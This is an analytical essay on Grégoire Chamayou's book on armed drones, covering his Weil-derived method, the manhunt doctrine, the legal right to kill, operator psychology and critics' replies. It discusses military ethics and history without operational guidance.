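# Grégoire Chamayou's critique of remote and automated killing in "Drone Theory"

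## The author, the book and its method

Grégoire Chamayou, born in 1976, is a French philosopher. In *Théorie du drone* (2013) he examined the armed drone, a remotely piloted aircraft that carries weapons. He argued that drones abolish reciprocity in war, meaning that each side can harm the other, and that killing then resembles hunting more than combat. He also warned that autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human decision, would remove the last human checks on state violence. Opponents of American drone strikes quickly took up the book, and some military ethicists attacked it just as quickly.

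### Chamayou's work

Chamayou is a researcher at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. Cairn.info's page *Grégoire Chamayou* lists him at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Lyon. He has since moved to the ENS in Paris, according to the author's note to *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital* (2026), his article on the cooling of data centres. He is also an editor, and in 2007 the publishing house La Découverte launched Zones, a list devoted to counterculture and new political radicalism, under his direction (La Découverte 2013).

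Chamayou's first book, *Les Corps vils* (2008), is a history of experiments on human beings in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Les Chasses à l'homme* (2010), translated as *Manhunts*, is a history of the pursuit of people as prey, from the slaves of antiquity to undocumented migrants in France. In *Cartographies of Capture*, Kieran Aarons (2013) identified violent capture as the theme that joins these two studies to the work on drones. Chamayou later turned from war to political economy with *La Société ingouvernable* (2018), translated as *The Ungovernable Society*, a genealogy of what he calls authoritarian liberalism.

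The small Paris press La Fabrique published *Théorie du drone* in 2013 as a pocket-sized volume of 363 pages. The New Press published Janet Lloyd's English translation in January 2015 as *A Theory of the Drone*, and Penguin's British edition is titled *Drone Theory*. A Spanish version, *Teoría del dron*, was published in Buenos Aires in 2016.

The book has five parts. In the first, on techniques and tactics, Chamayou traces the origins of the drone and the doctrine of hunting individuals from the air. The second is about what becomes of a military ethos of courage and sacrifice when soldiers run no risk. In the third, he attacks "necroethics", his name for a military ethics that sets out how to kill well and leaves aside whether one may kill at all. In the fourth, on legal philosophy, he asks what right to kill remains in a war in which only one side can die. The fifth is about the state's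 power over its own citizens and includes his discussion of autonomous weapons.

### The aircraft and the campaigns

The American military's dictionary defined a drone as a land, sea or air vehicle under remote or automatic control. In *Théorie du drone*, published by La Fabrique, Chamayou distinguishes remote control by human operators from autonomous control by robotic devices. The drones of 2013 combined both, and no army yet had an operational autonomous lethal robot. The book is about armed aircraft under remote control.

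Armed drones developed from reconnaissance aircraft. The United States flew reconnaissance drones over Vietnam but had all but abandoned them by the late 1970s, while Israel went on developing its own. In October 1983, two days after a bomb destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut, General P. X. Kelley visited the site in secret. Hours later, in Tel Aviv, Israeli officers showed him film of his visit that a small drone had taken from overhead. The episode helped to revive the American programmes. General Atomics designed the Predator in 1995 as a spy plane, and over Kosovo in 1999 it filmed targets and marked them with a laser for crewed F-16s to bomb. In a test on 16 February 2001, a Predator hit its target with a Hellfire, an anti-tank missile. Before the end of that year, Chamayou writes, Predators were attacking people in Afghanistan. Air Force users called the Predator's larger successor,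 the Reaper, a "hunter-killer".

The word "unmanned" is misleading, because running four Reapers takes around 160 people on the ground, according to Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (2014) in *An Ideology of the Drone*, the most detailed hostile review of the book. Chamayou's prelude reproduces the radio traffic of a Predator crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada who followed three vehicles through the Afghan mountains before dawn in February 2010. The pilot and the sensor operator sat side by side, in constant contact with a mission coordinator, a team of video analysts and a ground commander. When the analysts reported a child, the crew swore and doubted it; they counted some 21 men of fighting age and three rifles. The Predator had only one missile left, not enough for three vehicles, so two Kiowa helicopters opened fire first. The crew made out women and children only afterwards, one of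 them waving a flag. The attack killed 23 civilians and wounded 8, according to the geographer Derek Gregory, whose chapter-by-chapter blog series on the book includes Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 4*.

That was a military operation in a war zone. The CIA ran a separate campaign in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries officially at peace. Most of the controversy concerned targeted killing there, meaning a state's planned killing of a chosen individual who is not in its custody. Chamayou gives figures for the situation around 2012. The American armed forces then had more than 6,000 drones of all models, including over 160 Air Force Predators. Armed drone patrols had increased by 1,200 per cent between 2005 and 2011, and the United States was training more drone operators than fighter and bomber pilots combined. Estimates of the number killed in Pakistan alone between 2004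 and 2012 ranged from 2,640 to 3,474.

He also put the CIA's rate in Pakistan at one strike every four days, which was already out of date when the book appeared. Jeangène Vilmer counts 122 strikes there in 2010, 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Chamayou's figure fits the average for 2010 and 2011, but by 2012 the rate was closer to one a week.

### A method from Simone Weil

Chamayou takes his method from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in the 1930s that the worst possible way to study war is to start from the ends the fighters pursue. She proposed a method she called materialist, which starts from the means and works out what consequences necessarily follow from using them. Chamayou reads this as advice to analyze the mechanism of violence before turning to its moral justification. Anyone studying a weapon this way has to become something of a technician, but the aim is political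 knowledge.

Chamayou's premise is that people choose a weapon for a purpose, but the weapon then determines much of how they act. So instead of asking whether the end justifies the means, he asks what the choice of weapon itself imposes on its users, the enemy, the relation between the two, and the relation between a state and its own subjects.

Chamayou begins applying this method to the drone by considering distance. Every missile weapon, from the bow onwards, lengthens the gap between weapon and target. Remote control adds a second gap, between the operator and the weapon, which can be thousands of kilometres long. David Deptula, an Air Force general, described the advantage as the ability to "project power without projecting vulnerability". Chamayou concludes that only the other side can now be wounded. For the user of such a weapon, in Lloyd's translation, "it becomes a priori impossible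 to die as one kills". He presents this as the limit of an old tendency, since armies have always tried to strike from out of reach. He derives the rest of the book from this loss of reciprocity, examining the trouble that drones cause for the ideas of a battlefield, of courage and of war itself.

Chamayou qualifies his method in two ways that keep it from being crude technological determinism. He says that a weapon's effects are tendencies, often tangled together, which do not lead to any single outcome. He also recognizes that strategists choose weapons for their own reasons, and that the surest way to make a strategic choice last is to adopt equipment that makes the alternatives impracticable. For example, a government that replaces its infantry and interrogators with drones has made a decision that its successors will find hard to reverse.

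Chamayou calls what he has to say "openly polemical", in a passage that Anna Hadfield quotes in *A Theory of the Drone*, her review for Bard College's drone centre. He aims to give "discursive weapons" to opponents of the policy that drones serve. Jeangène Vilmer, who teaches ethics and the law of war to French officer cadets, concludes that the book aims more at indignation than at understanding. He also complains, with some justification, that Chamayou discredits opponents by pointing to their employers and their sources. But he then does the same thing by attributing Chamayou's position to his anti-capitalist politics, and neither tactic shows whether the argument is sound.

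### Weapon or policy?

Jeangène Vilmer's main objection is that the book "mistakes its target, or is mistitled". In his view it attacks the American policy of targeted killing, and the drone is merely the tool which that policy happened to use. He says that calling a book about one agency's killings a theory of the drone is like calling a book about Russian cyberattacks *A Theory of the Computer*. A state can also kill chosen individuals with snipers, commandos, cruise missiles or polonium, and drones fly far more surveillance missions than targeted killings. In Libya in 2011, French surveillance drones found rocket launchers that were firing on inhabited areas and passed their position to fighter jets. Italy had bought Reapers and left them unarmed, while Britain had armed its Reapers without adopting the American policy.

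Jeangène Vilmer is wrong on one point of fact. He writes that Chamayou is interested in the CIA's illegal strikes and not in the use of armed drones in wars such as Afghanistan, but the book opens with a military operation in Afghanistan. That prelude also fits Chamayou's own argument poorly, because crewed helicopters fired first, and their crews were in the air above the people they shot at. People who wanted to find weapons in a video feed misread it that morning. The operators' safety may have made them careless, but the transcript cannot show that it did.

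The rest of the objection assumes that a tool does not shape the ends it is used for, and Weil's method starts from the opposite assumption. Chamayou can accept the whole list of alternatives and still ask what risks each carries. Commandos can die or be captured, and a government has to explain that at home. A drone can watch a village for hours with no danger to its crew, so a government can keep up a campaign for years in places where it would never send troops. Jeangène Vilmer himself cites Michael Walzer, the American just war theorist, as someone who accepts drone strikes under tough constraints and condemns only their excessive use. But Walzer also supports the view that a weapon can change its owner's policy. He warns that because drones work so well, governments will probably loosen the rules on when to use them, little by little.

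Britain's experience partly supports the point. In August 2015, after Jeangène Vilmer had offered Britain as a counterexample, a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet authorised military action. Owning the aircraft gave the government the option to strike at short notice and at little risk, though it did not oblige the government to do so.

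The reply establishes less than the book's title suggests. American strikes in Pakistan fell by more than half between 2010 and 2012, although the United States still had the drones. A policy can therefore shrink while the weapon stays the same, and Chamayou's "tendencies" are loose enough to fit either a fall or a rise. To separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of American policy, one would need to compare states that have armed drones with similar states that do not, or one state before and after it acquired them. Chamayou says he takes most of his facts and examples from the United States, where the use of drones was most marked. That is a reasonable way to study the phenomenon in its purest form, but a poor way to find out how much of it comes from the weapon.

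Ordinary air support is a harder case for Chamayou than surveillance. Gregory points out on Geographical Imaginations that ground troops and their commanders in Afghanistan were clamouring for Predators and Reapers to provide close air support, and that when Barack Obama sent thousands more soldiers there in December 2009, drone operations increased too. In such a battle the enemy cannot hit the drone's crew but can still shoot at the troops on the ground. Chamayou is right that there is no reciprocity between the operator and the target, but there is still reciprocity between the two sides. His strongest conclusions, about war turning into slaughter, require both to be gone, which happens only where a state sends drones instead of soldiers.

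Drone campaigns also need an enemy without air defences. In his chapter on vulnerabilities, Chamayou reports Deptula's admission that in contested airspace most of the drones of the day would "start falling from the sky like rain". The crew in Nevada would be unharmed, but they could not continue the campaign. One-sided war therefore requires a particular kind of opponent and a decision to keep troops at home, as well as the weapon. Under those conditions, Chamayou's method explains why a campaign that would once have needed an invasion could become routine. Where they don't hold, the drone is much closer to Jeangène Vilmer's description of it.

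### Reception

The book was widely read in France. Its chief critic acknowledged this in a review first published in La Vie des idées (2013), and attributed the success to a public that had already made up its mind about drones. French-language scholars of drone warfare have since treated the book as a standard reference.

In English, the book reached activists and academics at the same time. Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of the antiwar group Code Pink, the anthropologist Ann Stoler and Gregory all recommended it on The New Press's page for *A Theory of the Drone*. Gregory called it "a virtuoso performance" there, although he had earlier written on his blog that it overstated one of its main claims, that drones mark the victory of counter-terrorism over counterinsurgency. A contributor to *Drone Cultures* (2015), an issue of the journal *Culture Machine*, credited Chamayou with the most rigorous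 version of the idea that the drone is more than a machine for watching and killing. In literary theory, *The Drone Penal Colony*, an essay in *Postmodern Culture*, adopted his argument that the zone of fire now follows the hunted person and so can extend to the whole world.

Reviewers were less sure that the material was new. Hadfield described the book as a compendium of objections, "a starter's handbook", and preferred the passages in which Chamayou turns from the familiar debate to moral philosophy. *Manic Pixie Drone War*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, objected to his use of Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator whose doubts Chamayou presents as extremely rare testimony. *Der Spiegel* and *GQ* had already told Bryant's story, and the reviewer thought repetition had made it a cliché. The New Inquiry's *Droning On* considered the book in light of the rise of Islamic State, which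 had grown under drone surveillance and led generals to discuss ground troops again.

La Fabrique still gave Chamayou an entry of his own in its *Rights List* (2025), the catalogue from which foreign publishers buy translations.

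## From combat to manhunt

### Two zones

Chamayou traces the idea behind the armed drone to John W. Clark, an engineer who was not thinking about war. In 1964 Clark surveyed ways of working in deadly places, such as the deep sea or a radioactive site. Engineers usually considered two options: a machine that works by itself, or a person in protective gear. Clark proposed a third, a machine in the hostile area controlled by someone in a safe one. He called such machines "telechiric", a word coined from the Greek for handling things at a distance.

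Machines can cross from Clark's safe zone into the hostile zone, but nothing dangerous may cross the other way. People in the safe zone patrol and exploit the hostile zone without living there. Clark had miners, firefighters and divers in mind. A reader replied that he had forgotten soldiering, the most dangerous trade of all. The reader first imagined robots fighting each other while the humans watched on television at home, but thought it likelier that telechiric (remotely operated) troops would face people who had no such machines, and that only those people would suffer casualties. The reader compared this to the conquests of imperial armies that had the Maxim gun when their opponents had spears.

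Chamayou thinks the armed drone has made that prediction come true. Because its operator stays in the safe zone, the people in the hostile zone have nobody to fight. Their best move is to hide or run, so combat turns into pursuit and the operator's main task becomes finding them.

### The manhunt doctrine

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush announced a new kind of war that would require an international manhunt. That year Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, became convinced that the United States could apply on a large scale the techniques Israel was using against Palestinians. According to Chamayou, Rumsfeld was thinking mainly of targeted killing, which Israel had just officially acknowledged. In 2002 Rumsfeld admitted that his department was badly organised for manhunts. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported at the time that many senior officers feared a return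 to Phoenix, the clandestine programme of assassination and torture in Vietnam.

George Crawford set out the doctrine most fully in a 2009 report published by the Joint Special Operations University, an American military college. He wanted to make manhunting a foundation of American strategy and called for a national agency to carry it out. The strategists preferred small, flexible units. Their cautionary example was General Pershing's 1916 expedition, in which a large force entered Mexico to catch the revolutionary Pancho Villa and failed.

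Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist, pictured war as a duel, in which each side must confront the other to win. In a manhunt, only the pursuer needs a confrontation, and the fugitive wins by avoiding one. The pursuers therefore spend most of their effort identifying and locating people, by mapping their contacts and looking for the "nodes" whose removal would break up a network. They also try to strike before a suspect poses an imminent threat.

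Crawford's call for a national manhunting agency implies that the country did not have one, and a president's rhetoric does not establish a doctrine. The practice is easier to document. A Reaper operator whom Chamayou quotes described working out "who the bad guys are" from their habits and then going through a cycle of "find, fix, track, target, attack". The drone made manhunts cheaper and safer for the pursuer, but the idea came from elsewhere. Bush and Rumsfeld chose the manhunt in 2001, when the armed Predator was only months old, and commandos killed the manhunt's most famous target, Osama bin Laden.

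Jeangène Vilmer finds the hunting comparison misleading. He argues that a hunter picks an animal at random, and the animal has done nothing to him, whereas a drone crew's target is supposed to be a terrorist, chosen for what he has done or might do. Jeangène Vilmer cites Mullah Fazlullah, the Pakistani Taliban leader who ordered the attack on the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai. The objection is fair to Chamayou's rhetoric, especially a line about eliminating enemies like rabbits. But it doesn't address his definition of a manhunt, which concerns who pursues and who evades and would also fit a police search for a guilty man.

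Hunters' objections to online hunting raise another difficulty for describing drone warfare as a manhunt. In 2004 a Texan named John Lockwood set up a website where customers could pay to shoot live animals on a ranch by remote control. Even the National Rifle Association objected, and the authorities soon banned it. A Houston police officer said this was killing, not hunting. Chamayou tells the story to ask why remote-controlled manhunts caused no such scandal. But the objectors thought a hunter has to be outdoors with the animal, and by that standard the drone operator isn't a hunter either.

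Chamayou also argues that a manhunt has no natural end. Its planners count the dead and lose sight of why people keep joining the other side. Baitullah Mehsud, a Pakistani Taliban leader, said that three months of recruiting had brought him 10 to 15 men, while a single American strike had brought him 150. Mehsud had reason to exaggerate, but American counterinsurgency manuals also warned against creating martyrs. Chamayou suspects that the answer from advocates of air power was to keep killing recruits as fast as they appeared, indefinitely.

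### The right to kill

In the fourth part of the book, Chamayou asks why soldiers may kill without committing a crime. One old answer is that war is a punishment and the enemy a convict with no right to fight back. Modern law is closer to the model of a duel. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf explained soldiers' impunity by a tacit agreement in which each side allows the other to kill in exchange for the same permission.

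Chamayou then argues that this permission means little to someone who can never use it. A man under a drone may have the legal right to kill its pilot, but he has no means of doing so. The exchange that excused the killing now exists only in law, and the killing is closer to execution. Chamayou grants that war is not a sport and that the two sides need not have equal weapons. He claims only that a fighter must have some chance to fight. He cites as a precedent Hugo Grotius, who wrote that the law of nations forbade poison. Poison takes away "the freedom to defend himself", in the words of the English edition as quoted in *The Drone Penal Colony*.

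According to Chamayou, the American legal scholar Paul Kahn had argued that soldiers may kill one another because each is defending himself against imminent danger. Without mutual risk, that justification no longer holds and war becomes a kind of policing. Chamayou prefers to base the right to kill on an agreement, as Pufendorf did, rather than on self-defence, but he reaches the same conclusion.

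Michael Walzer made a narrower objection after NATO's leaders declared, during the Kosovo war of 1999, that they would send no ground troops. He found nothing in the just war tradition against fighting from a safe distance, provided that soldiers aim at military targets. But he called it an impossible moral position to decide beforehand that some lives are expendable and others are not. In support, he cited Albert Camus's idea that one may not kill unless one is prepared to die. Chamayou points out that Camus was writing about Russian assassins who meant to die for their killings, and he takes Walzer's slip as a sign that riskless killing belongs to the ethics of assassination. The inference is ingenious, but a misapplied quotation is very weak evidence for it. Walzer later accepted drone strikes under strict constraints, so he cannot have thought that the killer's safety was enough to make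 a killing wrong.

The philosophers Bradley Strawser and Jeff McMahan disagree with Chamayou, arguing that the right to kill depends on the justice of the cause. They hold that someone who takes part in an unjust attack makes himself liable to defensive force and gains no right to kill the defenders. Whether the defenders are themselves at risk is irrelevant on this view, just as nobody asks a police marksman to stand within range of a hostage-taker. Strawser adds that there is a duty to spare soldiers needless risk. Chamayou replies that each side will call itself just, and that the law gives both the same rights because no one can settle which side is right during the war. This is a good reason to keep the law symmetrical, but it doesn't show that the law's permission to kill lapses when one side is safe.

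Lawyers can also base the permission to kill on status. Under the Geneva Conventions, members of a state's armed forces may fight because they belong to those forces, and the enemy may attack them even while they sleep or retreat. Insurgents in a civil war do not have this privilege, so a government can try them for murder even if they attacked only soldiers. In many of the conflicts that concern Chamayou, the legal permission to kill was therefore one-sided before drones were armed. If killing in war requires mutual permission, his objection applies to any weapon states use against insurgents.

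Chamayou argues more convincingly that strikes far from a battlefield fit neither war nor policing. Police must try to arrest a suspect and may kill only as a last resort against an imminent threat. A drone crew can only fire or hold fire, whereas an officer in a bulletproof vest, to which some defenders compare the drone, can still take a prisoner. The law of war permits much more killing than policing does, but it presupposes sustained fighting in an identifiable place. In 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes as lawful in armed conflict or in self-defence, without saying which applied when. Philip Alston, the United Nations investigator of extrajudicial executions, objected that these are radically different sets of rules. Kenneth Anderson, a jurist who supported the strikes, wanted the government to claim a separate right of "naked" self-defence,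 which Alston called a licence to kill.

However, Chamayou goes too far when he lists Pakistan among the places without an armed conflict. Jeangène Vilmer notes that the Pakistani air force flew more than 5,500 sorties over the north-western tribal areas between the end of 2008 and the end of 2010. There was plainly a war there, but that doesn't settle whether the United States or any given target was a party to it.

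### Kamikazes and courage

Chamayou treats the kamikaze, the Japanese suicide pilot of the Second World War, as the drone's opposite. He gives the kamikaze the motto "My body is a weapon" and the drone the motto "My weapon has no body". The ordinary soldier, who might die in combat, falls between the suicide attacker, who is certain to die, and the drone pilot, who cannot be killed in the attack.

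Chamayou also draws a historical link between the drone and the suicide pilot. In the mid-1930s Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the American company RCA, read that Japan was training suicide pilots. The United States already had radio-controlled aircraft, but operators could not guide them once they were out of sight. A suicide pilot could see the target and steer all the way to it. Zworykin suggested fitting a flying torpedo with an "electric eye" instead, so that a remote operator could steer it to the point of impact. Chamayou calls this an ancestor of both the guided bomb and the armed drone. By his own test it is closer to the bomb, because elsewhere he distinguishes drones from missiles by the fact that drones return.

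Chamayou uses the comparison to ask why Western commentators find suicide bombing so much more repugnant than drone strikes. Richard Cohen of the Washington Post called suicide bombing "downright repugnant" and wondered whether Americans had come to cherish life too much. Chamayou answers that it is their own lives that Americans cherish. He cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who observed that many people in the Middle East feel about drone strikes as Cohen feels about suicide bombers, and consider the strikes cowardly. Jeangène Vilmer suspects Chamayou of a certain admiration for the bombers. He also disputes the claim that poor people use their bodies and rich people use drones, since the kamikazes flew fighter-bombers with 250-kilogram bombs and al-Qaeda had Bin Laden's money. He is right about the economics, but finding both kinds of killing repugnant does not imply admiring either.

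The same problem troubled the armed forces. Armies had taught soldiers that courage means readiness to die, and by that standard the drone is a coward's weapon. Some of the fiercest early criticism came from Air Force pilots. Dos Gringos, a duo of fighter pilots, recorded a song celebrating the loss of a Predator drone. In September 2012, when the Pentagon was considering medals for drone operators, one of them, Colonel Eric Mathewson, told a reporter that valour means doing what is right for the right reasons rather than risking one's life. Chamayou sees this as redefining the word to suit the weapon. The Pentagon announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal in February 2013 but withdrew it two months later, after veterans objected that it would rank above medals for wounds and bravery in combat.

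### Nostalgia for the duel

Jeangène Vilmer finds Chamayou's argument nostalgic: "Ah, how much better it was when we died in war!" A reviewer at The New Inquiry similarly complained that the promised theory of the drone had turned into "a theory of the noble soldier". Both point out that killing from a distance is nothing new. Jeangène Vilmer calls the practice universal, citing weapons from javelins and catapults to submarines and missiles, and accuses Chamayou of singling out colonial massacres because they suit his politics.

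The charge that Chamayou is nostalgic for heroic combat is only half right. He says that the cult of sacrifice served to make butchery acceptable, and he quotes Walter Benjamin's mockery of heroism after the First World War. He even doubts that there ever was a heroic age. He describes a contradiction between what armies praise and what they now do, which doesn't require sharing their values. But the charge is fair for the legal chapters, where he relies on the duel as a standard.

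Chamayou concedes that killing from a distance has a long history but denies that this history excuses it. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian force with Maxim guns lost 48 men and killed about 10,000. Such precedents show that the practice is old, which is no reason to approve of it. But they do weaken the claim that the drone made a radical break. Chamayou himself quotes an early twentieth-century writer who said that the crews of the first military submarines were invulnerable and treated war as a kind of hunt. Their invulnerability lasted until surface ships could detect submarines.

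### The people at the screens

In early interviews, drone operators openly compared their work to video games, and one called it "a gamer's delight". By 2012 pilots were telling a New York Times reporter, a little defensively, that they were not just playing games, and the press had taken up the opposite story of the traumatised operator. Chamayou distrusts that story. A 2008 Associated Press article said that crews suffered the same stresses as soldiers on the battlefield, yet none of those it quoted had been particularly troubled by their missions. He thinks the story helped the military by making operators look like real soldiers and the killing look humane.

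Chamayou's main evidence is a study by the military researcher Hernando Ortega, whom the English edition calls Hugo. Ortega tested operators for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and reported, "We haven't diagnosed any pilots with PTSD". He mentioned one possible case, in a sensor operator. Crews complained of rotating shifts, long hours, boredom and strain on their families, much as night nurses do. Some also felt a kind of guilt, which Ortega did not study.

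Chamayou then argues that Ortega could not have found PTSD, because the American psychiatric manual defined it by a threat to the patient's own body. This is wrong on his own evidence, since the definition he quotes also covered people who witness a death. He sets that clause aside because operators cause the deaths, but they also watch those deaths on screen. His argument became even harder to defend with the manual's fifth edition, published in 2013, which included repeated or extreme exposure to the distressing details of traumatic events, and allowed exposure through electronic media when it is part of someone's work.

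Later research found more cases than Ortega had, though not an epidemic. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports a symptom-checklist survey of 1,084 operators, in which 4.3 per cent reported a pattern of symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate was 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment and under 1 per cent in the operators' own medical records. The gap between the survey and the records may mean that operators avoid seeking a diagnosis. Otto and Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for age and experience.

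Chamayou suggests a better measure, the stress that comes from having inflicted violence. The psychologist Rachel MacNair proposed this category on the evidence of people such as executioners who had nightmares about the condemned. Drone crews would be a good test of it, since they kill without being in danger. The overall rates above cannot show whether killing causes such stress, because they mix crews who have fired with crews who have only watched. Researchers would have to compare the two groups and control for workload.

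Chamayou worries more about operators who feel nothing. Dave Grossman, a psychologist and former soldier, argued that killing gets easier with distance. Chamayou sees that drones complicate this rule, because crews are thousands of kilometres away but may watch a man with his children for weeks and then see the missile hit him. The screen also protects them, since faces are too blurred to recognise and the victim never sees them. They drive home after each shift, and those who cope best can put the work out of their minds. Chamayou fears that air forces will select for this ability and so recruit people who do not connect what they do with who they are. This fear is plausible, but he supports it mostly with quotations from a few operators.

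A reviewer at The New Inquiry objected that Chamayou pays so much attention to drone operators that he leaves out the people they kill. This objection is too harsh, since he also quotes residents of Waziristan on the fear of constant surveillance. One said that neighbours in Datta Khel, which drones had struck more than thirty times in three years, had lost their minds and lived shut up in a room.

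### When both sides have drones

Jeangène Vilmer wrote in 2014 that Chamayou's theory works only if Americans alone have armed drones. He counted 87 countries with drones of some kind and complained that the book did not discuss Iran's and China's. A Chinese copy of the Reaper was already on sale for about a million dollars.

The criticism is partly unfair, because Chamayou says in his chapter on vulnerabilities that cheap weapons of this kind are bound to spread. He describes hobbyists building drones for a few hundred dollars and cites the Russian researcher Eugene Miasnikov, who feared that attackers would fly them into stadiums or military compounds. Iraqi insurgents had already intercepted Predator video with $26 software. Chamayou also predicts that enemies who cannot reach the soldiers will attack civilians, so a state that protects its troops completely puts its own population at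 risk. But he imagines the danger as hackers and homemade bombs and says almost nothing about two armies fighting each other with drones, which Jeangène Vilmer anticipated better.

Events in 2025 partly confirmed both predictions. In the spring, Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks, according to the Associated Press, so even an armed movement could inflict serious losses on the aircraft at the centre of the book. In May, India and Pakistan sent drones across their border at each other. On 1 June, Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries hidden inside Russia and hit bombers at bases far behind the front, in Russia's supposed safe zone.

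The war in Ukraine also changed the operator's position. Many pilots there wear video goggles and steer a cheap explosive drone into its target, a weapon that is almost exactly Zworykin's torpedo with an electric eye. They usually work close enough to the front for the enemy to find them, and both armies deliberately target the other's drone crews. Because these pilots can be killed while attacking, they do not fit Chamayou's first premise, that the weapon's user is out of reach, which was true of long-range aircraft flown from Nevada against people without air defences.

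Yet pursuit continued after the risk became mutual. A drone pilot can still chase a single soldier across a field, and the soldier often cannot hit back, even if someone on his own side is looking for the pilot. Civilians have even less protection. In May 2025 the United Nations commission of inquiry on Ukraine reported that Russian operators had deliberately attacked civilians travelling on foot, by bicycle or by car in and around Kherson, and had killed almost 150 of them since the previous July. The commission classed the attacks, which residents called a "human safari", as the crime against humanity of murder.

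## The humanitarian defence of drones and the choice of targets

### The duty to avoid needless risk

Defenders of armed drones count the operator's safety in the weapon's favour. Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that a state with suitable drones has a duty to use them. He starts from a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that it is wrong to order someone to take a lethal risk without good reason. A commander who sends a soldier to defuse a bomb that a robot could defuse just as well wrongs that soldier, and Strawser thinks the same holds for pilots. As Chamayou reports the argument, a state must protect people who fight for a just cause as fully as it can without making them less able to fight justly. Drones take the pilot out of danger, so on this view a state should use them instead of crewed aircraft unless it would lose significant military capability.

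Strawser does not accept making soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk. If drones made it harder to tell combatants from civilians, or to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, he would rule them out. He expects drones to make both easier, partly because an Israeli manufacturer reported that the picture sharpens as the missile nears its target, and partly because a crew in no danger can wait before firing.

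NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 helps explain the appeal of this argument. NATO made its pilots fly above 15,000 feet to keep them out of reach of air defences, and they flew 38,004 sorties in 78 days without losing a crew member. But NATO officials admitted to Amnesty International that a crew at that height could confirm a target and still not know whether civilians had gathered beside it. The pilots' safety increased the danger to the people they had come to protect. A drone pilot is safe whatever the drone's altitude, and the camera can stay on the target for hours. If the camera shows enough, protecting soldiers no longer requires putting civilians in greater danger.

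### Soldiers and foreign civilians

In a 2005 article on fighting terrorism, Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, then a major general, rejected the view that a state's duty to limit deaths among its own soldiers comes last. They wrote that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, whose life is as precious as anyone else's. They concluded that the state must put its soldiers' lives above those of foreign civilians outside its control.

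Michael Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit called this position false and dangerous. They argued that the line between combatants and non-combatants exists to confine war to people who can do harm. Soldiers should therefore take as much care among the other side's civilians as among their own, even if it puts them at greater risk. Walzer and Margalit have the stronger argument. If soldiers' lives are worth as much as anyone's, that doesn't make them worth more than a foreign child's. Kasher and Yadlin base their ranking on citizenship, but the law of war protects civilians whatever their nationality.

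Chamayou treats this nationalism of self-preservation as the guiding principle of the ethics of drones. This is unfair to Strawser, who by Chamayou's own summary forbids any transfer of risk to civilians. But Strawser measures that risk against the weapons armies used before, so the value of his condition depends on how sound that comparison is.

### Killing well

Chamayou contrasts necroethics with the traditional idea of ethics as a doctrine of living well and dying well. He argues that once the public accepts that drones are precise, discussion moves from whether the killing should happen at all to procedures and casualty counts, and critics have to prove that the weapon performs worse than promised.

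Chamayou sets this technical language beside the testimony of Sadaullah Wazir, who lost both legs and an eye in a strike in Pakistan. While Wazir lay unconscious, news organisations announced that the attack had probably killed Ilyas Kashmiri, a senior figure in al-Qaeda. The attack had not killed him, and they later announced his death twice more. Chamayou writes that people like Wazir ask for the killing to stop, not for transparency and correct figures. But opponents of the killing need correct figures too, if only to expose false reports like the one about Kashmiri.

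Chamayou also objects to the idea of a humanitarian weapon. He argues that humanitarian work means caring for people in distress, whereas a drone's defenders take credit for the people it might have killed but didn't. He draws on the architect Eyal Weizman and the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who warned that people who choose a lesser evil quickly forget that they chose an evil.

Jeangène Vilmer answers that ethics is largely about lesser evils. International law already ranks weapons by the suffering they cause, banning expanding bullets and permitting ordinary ones, so a drone can be more humane than a bomber even if it is not humane in itself. He is right. Arendt's warning is no reason to prefer the greater evil, though it is a reason to keep requiring a justification for each strike.

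### Compared with what?

A CIA officer invited critics to compare drone strikes with the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Chamayou replies that nearly any weapon would look good in that comparison. He argues that the officer compared two kinds of aircraft when he should have compared the drone with other current ways of doing the same job. When the United States set out to kill Osama bin Laden, nobody proposed destroying the town he lived in, and the choice was between a drone and commandos.

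Jeangène Vilmer accepts the principle but disputes the list of alternatives. American planners also considered using modern bombers and Tomahawk cruise missiles against Bin Laden. They sent commandos to collect documents, confirm his identity and remove the body, not to spare the neighbours.

Chamayou and Jeangène Vilmer compare the Hellfire missile with different weapons. Chamayou gives it a lethal radius of 15 metres and a wounding radius of 20 metres, against a lethal radius of 3 metres for a hand grenade. Jeangène Vilmer merges the Hellfire's two figures into a "lethal radius" of 15 to 20 metres. He gives the Tomahawk a lethal radius of about 30 metres and the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, a blast radius of about 200 metres.

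A lethal radius is the distance within which an explosion is likely to kill. A blast radius is the much larger distance within which it may do some harm. The Hellfire's 15 metres can therefore be compared with the Tomahawk's figure, but not with the bomb's 200 metres, which is a blast radius. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so by these numbers a Tomahawk endangers four times as much ground as a Hellfire, and a Hellfire 25 times as much as a grenade. These figures describe missiles, not aircraft. The United States has since built a Hellfire that kills with blades instead of an explosive charge.

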